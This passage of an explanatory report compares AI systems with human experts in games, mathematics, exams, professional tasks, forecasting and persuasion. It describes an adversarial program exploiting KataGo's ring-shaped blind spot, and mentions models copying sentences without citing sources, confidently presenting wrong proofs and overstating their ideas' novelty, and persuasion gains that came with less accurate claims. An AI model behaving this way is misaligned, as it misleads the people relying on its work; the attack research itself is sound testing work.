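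Two hours of practice also doesn't make anyone an expert. In 2019, Marin Toromanoff and colleagues compared leading programs with human world records and found the programs far behind on most games. So "above human level" on Atari usually meant better than a competent player with a little practice, not superhuman in the sense used here.

### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Ordinary amateurs could easily beat their program, but it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

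In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. A decent amateur would notice the danger, but KataGo's network rates ring-shaped groups as safe until it is too late to save them.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The same method also worked against another program, Leela Zero.

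KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: several rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the ring.

KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally. A rating measures a program's average results against the usual opponents, who don't normally build rings, so it doesn't show how the program will do against someone looking for its mistakes. People have blind spots too, but a human champion who lost a ring of stones would probably not make the same mistake 14 times.

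### Language models at chess

Unlike these programs, which were all built to play games, general language models were not designed for chess. They were trained on a great deal of writing about it, but until recently most played it very badly. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average. They lost about 75%, nearly always because they broke the rules or failed to give a valid move.

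OpenAI's o3 did much better, but its rating depends heavily on the test. Kolasani and colleagues estimated 758 for o3 at a low reasoning setting, slightly above the Chess.com average. Their test didn't show the model the earlier moves of the game. After o3 won an exhibition tournament for language models in August 2025, Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gave it an estimated human rating of 1686, which would make it a decent club player.

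In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues rated newer models by having each play 32 games against chess programs of known strength. ChessBenchLLM, a hobby project, also uses such programs to rate models. The table compares the two sets of ratings, with models at their "high" reasoning setting unless noted. Both sets use rating scales from the website Lichess, but Bhaskar and colleagues use the scale for fast games and ChessBenchLLM uses the one for slow games.

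| Model | Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 | ChessBenchLLM, November 2026 (games) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | – | 2243 (13) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 (18) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 1587 (23) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 1996 (61) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 735 (14) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 1783 (4) |

The sources agree closely on Gemini 3.1 Pro but differ by more than 1,000 points on GPT-5.6 Luna, so a single rating is not very reliable. Small samples explain only part of the disagreement. Plausible ratings for Gemini 4 Carbon range from 2038 to 2449, but the ranges for Luna and Sol fall well below the higher figures.

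The best language models seem to be strong amateurs. ChessBenchLLM estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 on the International Chess Federation's scale, which is below master level. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730 on their own scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro's expected score against such a player is about 4.5%.

Language models also sometimes attempt illegal moves, which chess engines never do. GPT-5.6 Sol's first choice of move was legal 98.7% of the time on ChessBenchLLM. If the errors are independent, it would attempt at least one illegal move in about 41% of games in which it makes 40 moves. The benchmark allows one retry, so most of these attempts don't lose the game. The benchmark's maintainer expects the models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting repeated weaknesses, as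 Pelrine did with KataGo.

Progress hasn't been steady either. On ChessBenchLLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct rates 1643 and GPT-4 rates 6, although both models date from 2023. An independent estimate quoted in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) puts a GPT-3.5 model at about 1750. Chess skill apparently depends a good deal on the details of training, as well as on a model's general ability.

The same kind of network can play far better with specialised training. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates a rating of 2630 for a language model trained on chess games. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to a chess network so it could use the network's analysis of the board while writing. After seven rounds of further training, the combined system reached a rating of 2697 and could explain its moves in words. An early version without the chess network lost every game.

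Language models now compete at other games too. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced contests in poker and in Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the liars among them. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings for both chess and Werewolf. The models played only against other language models, so the Werewolf ranking doesn't show whether either Gemini model could fool experienced human players.

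## Mathematics from primary school to open research problems

General language models still play chess below master level, but they have advanced much further in mathematics. In 2021 the best model did slightly worse than primary-school children on word problems. In November 2026 a model helped prove a statement that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

### Anthony's pencils

OpenAI's *grade school math* introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems whose answer key was later found to contain errors. "A small sample" of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on some of the problems, and OpenAI's newest system at the time scored 55% on the same ones.

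*OpenAI's Approach to Solve Math Word Problems* (KDnuggets, 2021) includes this example: Anthony has 50 pencils. He gives half to Brandon, then three-fifths of the rest to Charlie. How many does he keep?

1. Half of 50 is 25, so 25 pencils remain.
2. Three-fifths of 25 is 15, so Charlie gets 15.
3. Anthony keeps 25 − 15 = 10.

The arithmetic in GSM8K problems is easy, but each problem takes between two and eight steps and every step has to be right, so small error rates compound. In one problem, Anthony has 50 pencils, gives away half, and then gives away three-fifths of the remainder. Someone who takes three-fifths of all 50 instead will have him giving away 55 pencils in total.

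Models in 2021 wrote their solutions one token at a time and couldn't go back to correct a mistake. OpenAI therefore trained a second network, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution was right. For each problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier ranked highest. It solved nearly twice as many problems as a version of GPT-3 trained without a verifier.

OpenAI doesn't say how many children took the test, so the five-point gap can't show that they were better than the machine. The scores suggest that both were at roughly the same level on these problems. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, told the newspaper Mint that he remembers jumping up and down at results he would laugh at today.

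### From the SAT to the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2023, GPT-4 answered most GSM8K problems correctly and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test. OpenAI put this SAT score at the 89th percentile, so about one test-taker in nine did at least as well.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is much harder, and only students who have done well in earlier contests can enter. In the year that Chen took it, he was one of 9 entrants out of 8,586 who got every question right. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* gives a score of 83% for OpenAI's o1 on this exam in September 2024, and a reported 100% for xAI's Grok 4 less than a year later. The o1 score came from a majority vote over 64 attempts at each question, while single attempts averaged 74%.

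At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. Each country can send at most six school students, so even an average contestant is exceptional for their age.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Contestants at gold level | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | 28 (silver level) | About 10%, with 29 or more | Two mathematicians whom the company invited |
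| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 (gold level) | About 10%, with 35 or more | The Olympiad's own markers |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 35 (gold level) | About 10%, with 35 or more | Three former medallists whom the company recruited |

The 2024 result was not achieved under contest conditions. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the system needed two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. In 2025 both companies' systems solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Five of the 641 contestants solved all six.

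Google DeepMind's 2025 score is the only one that the organisers marked, and they assessed only the proofs. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies used or whether people had helped. The article also notes that a system may write many solutions and submit the best, as if several students had worked separately and handed in one paper. In a parallel test, five models then publicly available produced no complete solutions, so gold-level performance in July 2025 seems to have been limited to unreleased systems.

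### Learning from answers that a program can check

Mathematics suits a type of training that needs very little human judgement. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a simple program can compare a model's final answers with the key. A company can have its model write 64 solutions to such a question. If five are right, training adjusts the network to make the reasoning in those five more likely. Nobody has to read the solutions, so the company can repeat this with millions of questions. Essays and business plans suit this training less well because they need judges, who disagree about quality.

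A right answer can come from bad reasoning. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 36/64 into 3/4, which is wrong. A model that gets credit only for its final answers could learn such tricks.

Formal proof checking removes this problem. Lean, the most widely used system for it, is a programming language for mathematical arguments. To show that two even numbers have an even sum, a person might write 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In Lean, every step must follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem, including the step of taking out the common factor. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step fails. The proof-writing part of Google DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad system learned from such checks, using AlphaZero's method with proof steps in place of board moves.

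OpenAI's 2025 system reached Olympiad level without formal checking. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a language model doing mathematics, not a specialised formal system.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems written by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, missing one problem. OpenAI also listed scores of 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

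Between those dates, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version that cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answer keys probably lowered the early scores, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original answers had been wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%.

Reported Tier 4 scores usually come without a human baseline. In 2025 Epoch AI gave a sample of FrontierMath problems, mostly from the easier tiers, to eight teams of mathematicians and strong students. The teams averaged about 19% in four and a half hours, and together they solved about 35% of the problems. A single mathematician would presumably do worse, because the problems come from many fields.

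### First Proof

Most FrontierMath problems require only an answer, whereas research mathematicians have to produce proofs. A project called First Proof tests the ability to write proofs, using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so the solutions are very unlikely to have been in a model's training data.

The first round took place in February 2026. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that when the organisers tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the models confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct. OpenAI said that at least six of its own attempts were probably correct, but human experts had worked with its models during the week, and mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of the six.

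The June round had stricter rules. Only publicly available models could take part, and anonymous experts marked the proofs. A team from ETH Zurich won with a system that used three chatbots to criticise and improve ChatGPT's answers. It solved six of the ten problems, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a report for a Chinese science newspaper. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the number as "six or seven", so one solution may have been borderline.

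On some of the problems that no system solved, the models never found a key idea in the human proof, and on others they had the right approach but couldn't complete the details. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, thinks these problems were further from anything in the published literature than the rest, though not necessarily harder.

First Proof (2026) reports much better results from October. Five systems had 24 hours and one attempt at each of ten new problems, and wrong answers lost marks. About 30 referees marked the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Together, the systems solved all ten problems. ProofCouncil, which had won in June, solved nine for $1,888, GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36, and a system built on Kimi K3 solved none. By the organisers' count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than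 in June, though some of that gain could come from an easier set of problems.

No person took the test in the June round, although *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) treated it as a human victory. Ten researchers had each solved the one problem they contributed, with as much time as they needed. The human score is therefore 100% by construction, much like "100% solvable by humans" on the ARC-AGI puzzles. A specialist in topology would probably struggle to prove new results in statistics and dynamics within a day, so it is likely that no individual mathematician could solve nine of the ten problems under the same conditions. However, the test favours fairly short arguments, since the organisers accept only problems with proofs of at most 12 pages.

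### The Navier–Stokes proof

Some of the 2026 claims concern problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI's most prominent such claim is the September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as the speed, grows without limit in a finite time.

A simpler equation shows the difference. If a speed v starts at 1 and grows at the rate v², then v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If it grows only at the rate v, it becomes enormous but always stays finite. In a real fluid, friction opposes such growth, so it is hard to tell which kind of behaviour will occur. OpenAI's proof shows that a blow-up is possible.

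About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which NPR estimates would cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, were also close to a solution, working with the help of AI. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. The company denies using their work.

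Mathematicians trust the result mainly because Lean accepts the accompanying code. But Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean hasn't certified the proof that mathematicians have spent weeks trying to understand.

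### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model, on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so the published results cover about 9% of them. The model may have solved more, because OpenAI released only results it considered significant. The company has not said which problems were too hard for the model, and a list of them would be very useful for judging its ability.

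Only 127 of the solved problems initially came with Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later put the share of main results with a formal proof at about 42%. People must check the rest, and reading hundreds of long papers could take years. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These are a small share of the 722 papers, but they come from the company's own first checks and are weak evidence of how many errors remain.

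OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, argues that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true, but it can't show how much help the model had in finding it.

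On 26 October OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Outsiders cannot assess the claim because the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The most thoroughly checked major result came from Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, often described as the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis says that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes below x stays close to a known estimate.

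OpenAI's October papers included a weaker claim, that no zeros have real part above 7/8. Ignoring smaller factors, this would limit the error in the estimate to x^(7/8), compared with x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For x = 10²⁴, these limits are 10²¹ and 10¹².

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and no ordinary paper accompanies it. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) states full confidence in the result. The communities used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. An error is still conceivable, but all of the checkers would have to miss it.

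The formal prize process is much slower. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Choosing problems, building theory and giving credit

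There is now a good case that AI systems are superhuman at settling precisely stated conjectures when they have enough computing power. If most of the October results hold up, AI systems will have solved more open problems across more fields in a few weeks than any mathematician on record. The Riemann proof is less clear evidence of what machines can do alone, because it was joint work.

Alpöge's announcement, reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an unusually specific account of who did what. He thought of combining two earlier ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding real one. Claude then "far outpaced" him and suggested a crucial detail of the construction. Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did much of the hardest work. People had also chosen the famous problems in OpenAI's releases, some of them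 more than a century earlier. None of these results shows whether a model can pose a question that mathematicians will think worth spending years on.

Theory-building is difficult to judge so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The proof may well contain one, but someone has to find it in 17 million lines of code. Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. Great mathematicians have usually also shown others how to use their ideas, and on that measure the machines have achieved little so far. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a colleague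 of its author as saying that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of the October papers "straight into the bin".

In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could shut down lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed the letter.

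Citation is easier to measure, and the models are still weak at it. In the June round of First Proof, Williams found that several models had borrowed methods from earlier papers, and sometimes copied sentences word for word, without naming the source. By October the referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The other models in ProofCouncil may have helped, since they could check each other's work. The referees don't seem to have marked the human proofs in the same way, so there is no baseline for how well mathematicians cite in a first draft.

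People can also give a model too much credit. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had located solutions other people had already published. This was still useful as a literature search.

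## Expert knowledge and professional work

Outside mathematics, researchers have nothing as strict as Lean for checking a specialist's work. They compare machines with specialists mainly by setting exam questions with known answers, asking professionals to judge finished work, or timing how long skilled people take to do a task. The same model can look far better on one of these measures than on another.

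### Three human scores for GPQA

GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has 198 questions, and its human baseline depends on which specialists took it. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% for people with doctorates, though that figure seems to come from the larger GPQA set. Stanford HAI uses 81.2%, the score of the experts who checked the questions. OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates, who scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

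The 81.2% probably overstates an ordinary specialist's accuracy, because the checkers' answers helped decide which questions went into Diamond. The set consists mostly of questions that the experts got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong. OpenAI's recruits had no part in that selection.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that o1 was the first model to beat such experts, scoring about 78%. In single attempts, it scored 93% on physics questions but only 65% on chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that this didn't make o1 more capable than someone with a doctorate in all respects. A few months later, o3 became the first model to beat the stricter baseline of 81.2%, scoring 87.7%.

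Machines are now well above all three human scores. As of 1 September, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 95.45% (189 of 198 questions). The company has stopped running the test on new models because the test is saturated.

### An exam that no one person could pass

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be much harder to saturate. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, partly for a share of $500,000 in prizes (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating a Roman-era tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script. About 41% of the questions are mathematical.

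Questions submitted to Humanity's Last Exam went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed them. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. The first scores were therefore bound to be low, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%. No similar filter removed questions that people could answer.

The exam's published results include no human score. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) says that experts score around 90% in their own fields, but doesn't explain who took the test or how. A proper baseline would need specialists in more than 100 subjects, each answering questions written by someone else.

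A single person would do very badly on the whole exam. Suppose a specialist's field makes up 1% of it, or 25 questions, and she gets 90% of those right. She guesses on the rest, of which 24% are multiple-choice with at least five options. Her score would be at most about

(0.9 × 25 + 0.2 × 0.24 × 2,475) / 2,500 ≈ 6%

A mathematician or a widely read scientist would do better. Still, o1's score of 8.0% might have been higher than most specialists' scores, though many people took it as a failure.

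Claude Opus 5.5 now ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* with 61.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. In Moonshot AI's July comparison, tools raised Claude Fable 5's score from 53.3% to 63.0% and Kimi K3's from 43.5% to 56.0%. No individual could plausibly match the breadth these scores require, but a model that achieves them doesn't necessarily know more about hummingbird anatomy than a specialist does.

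Some of the gain may come from models having seen the questions in training, because the questions have been public since early 2025, although the organisers keep a private set to detect this. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) compares developers' preparation for such tests to cramming. Faulty answers are another problem. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse judged that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers.

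### Work that professionals judge blind

Exam questions have short answers, whereas a lawyer or an engineer is usually paid for a document, a design or a plan. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

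Professionals compared a model's work with that of a human in their own occupation, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the evaluation launched, with judges preferring its work or calling it a tie in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Because ties count in the model's favour, equal performance gives a score above 50%. If judges call 10% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, the model scores 55%. GPT-5.5 scores well above any plausible threshold for equality, but that result was reported by its developer. Pairs of expert judges in the original study agreed only about 71% of the time.

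More recent results mostly come from GDPval-AA, an adaptation by Artificial Analysis that rates models against each other. Moonshot AI's July table lists ratings of 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's 266-point lead over GPT-5.5 means its work should beat the older model's about 82% of the time, but the table includes no human professionals for comparison.

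### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tested AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and video games. The projects had taken the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 29. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

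One month earlier, Opus 4.1 had roughly matched professionals in nearly half of the GDPval comparisons. The type of work explains much of the difference. Many of the freelance projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models, which AI systems of the time handled poorly. They also often required several consistent files. Some systems delivered corrupt files or stopped partway through. GDPval tasks are shorter and mostly require documents, spreadsheets or slides.

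The 2.5% figure is more than a year old and is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. But it does show that a machine can do well on selected tasks from a profession and still fail at almost every complete job of another kind.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, puts tasks of very different lengths on one scale by recording how long skilled people take when they succeed at them. Most of the tasks are in software. METR then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time for tasks that it succeeds on 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

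METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P / (1 − P) = (H / t)^k

where P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The curve fits these results exactly if H is 60 minutes and k is 1. At 15 minutes, for example, H / t is 4, so the model should succeed four times for every failure. Real results never fit perfectly, so METR's software looks for the values of H and k that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

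The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply that k is about 0.8, which gives the other rows of this table.

| Chance of success | Length of task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 26% | 8 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

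GPT-5's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon because its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It sometimes completes tasks that take a person a day, but fails some that take ten minutes. A model with the same 50% horizon whose success rate fell faster would succeed more often on short tasks and less often on long ones.

The lower rows of the table depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's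 80% horizon falls in this flat range, where a small change in its success rate could move the estimate by many minutes.

### The latest time horizons

Estimates for newer models are much longer and less certain. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours, and a correction later reduced the estimate to about 12 hours. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. When a model completes nearly all the tasks in a set, the few that remain provide little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

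Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On METR's earlier plot, the time horizon had doubled about every four months.

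Whether these horizons apply to ordinary work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the models can handle only far shorter tasks in real work, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's plot predicted. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a program can mark. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so the pattern may not hold for every company.

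### Programming contests

Programming contests suit machines because each problem has a precise statement and automatic tests. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, under the same limits as human contestants, with 50 submissions per problem and ten hours in total. It scored 213 points, placing it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362 and passed the gold-medal threshold.

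A year later, OpenAI's system would have come sixth among about 330 contestants under the normal limits. In September 2025, another OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved 11. That result is superhuman for this one contest, although the three students on each team had to share a computer.

People stayed ahead slightly longer in contests where problems have no single right answer. In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's entry in a final in Tokyo, where contestants had ten hours to keep improving their solutions to a problem too large to solve perfectly. OpenAI's entry came second, ahead of the other 11 finalists, who were among the best programmers in the world.

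### Forecasting against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly predicted world events much more accurately than others. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with language models using the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

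In October 2025 the superforecasters' average score was 0.081 and the best model's was 0.101, where lower is better. This is roughly the difference between always giving the actual outcome a 72% chance and always giving it 68%. The best models had already overtaken the general public. From the trend, the institute estimated that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

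### Persuasion and creative ideas

Machines seem to have become more persuasive than even trained experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and co-authors, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changes in what people say they believe. But a good adviser must also be accurate, and in earlier experiments Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

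Tests of creativity show why machines should be compared separately with average people and with the best. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas were better on average, partly because many people gave dull answers, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots' best. In a much larger comparison, researchers asked 100,000 people and several models for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the participants did better on average than any model tested. These models are old, and listing unrelated words is very different from writing a novel.

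In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, reviewers judged a model's ideas for AI research more novel than those of human researchers. For a follow-up in 2025, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea from either the model or another person. After reviewers saw the finished projects, scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, so judging the ideas alone had overstated the model's ability.

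### Why a better score may not replace a specialist

Reliability is one obstacle. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives November 2026 scores of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. There is no human baseline for these scores, but an employer would be unlikely to let a system that scored this low run payroll unsupervised. Models have also been bad at recognising when they are likely to be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5's stated confidence typically differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

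An unreliable system can still save time if someone checks its work. Suppose a task takes a specialist seven hours and checking a machine's draft takes one. If the draft is good enough with probability p, and the specialist otherwise starts again, the expected time is

1 + 7 × (1 − p) hours

When half the machine's drafts are usable, the work takes 4.5 hours, which saves more than a third of the time. When only a tenth are usable, it takes 7.3 hours, which is longer than working without the machine. Both figures depend on the specialist noticing every serious mistake. Even in the favourable case, the work requires someone who could have done the whole task.

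Some goals are also too unclear to specify or check automatically. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training models for such work is difficult too, because it may take years to find out whether, for example, a research direction was a good choice.

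Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems about black holes. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company's more detailed safety report, in which teams of experts used the model on research problems for 16 hours. In the exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model, and graders estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were.

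The best evidence of large effects on real expert work comes from METR's study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. The AI mainly assists human researchers, who remain in control. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

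Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the total time would fall by only about half. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but he notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

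## Whether one score can place a machine on the human scale

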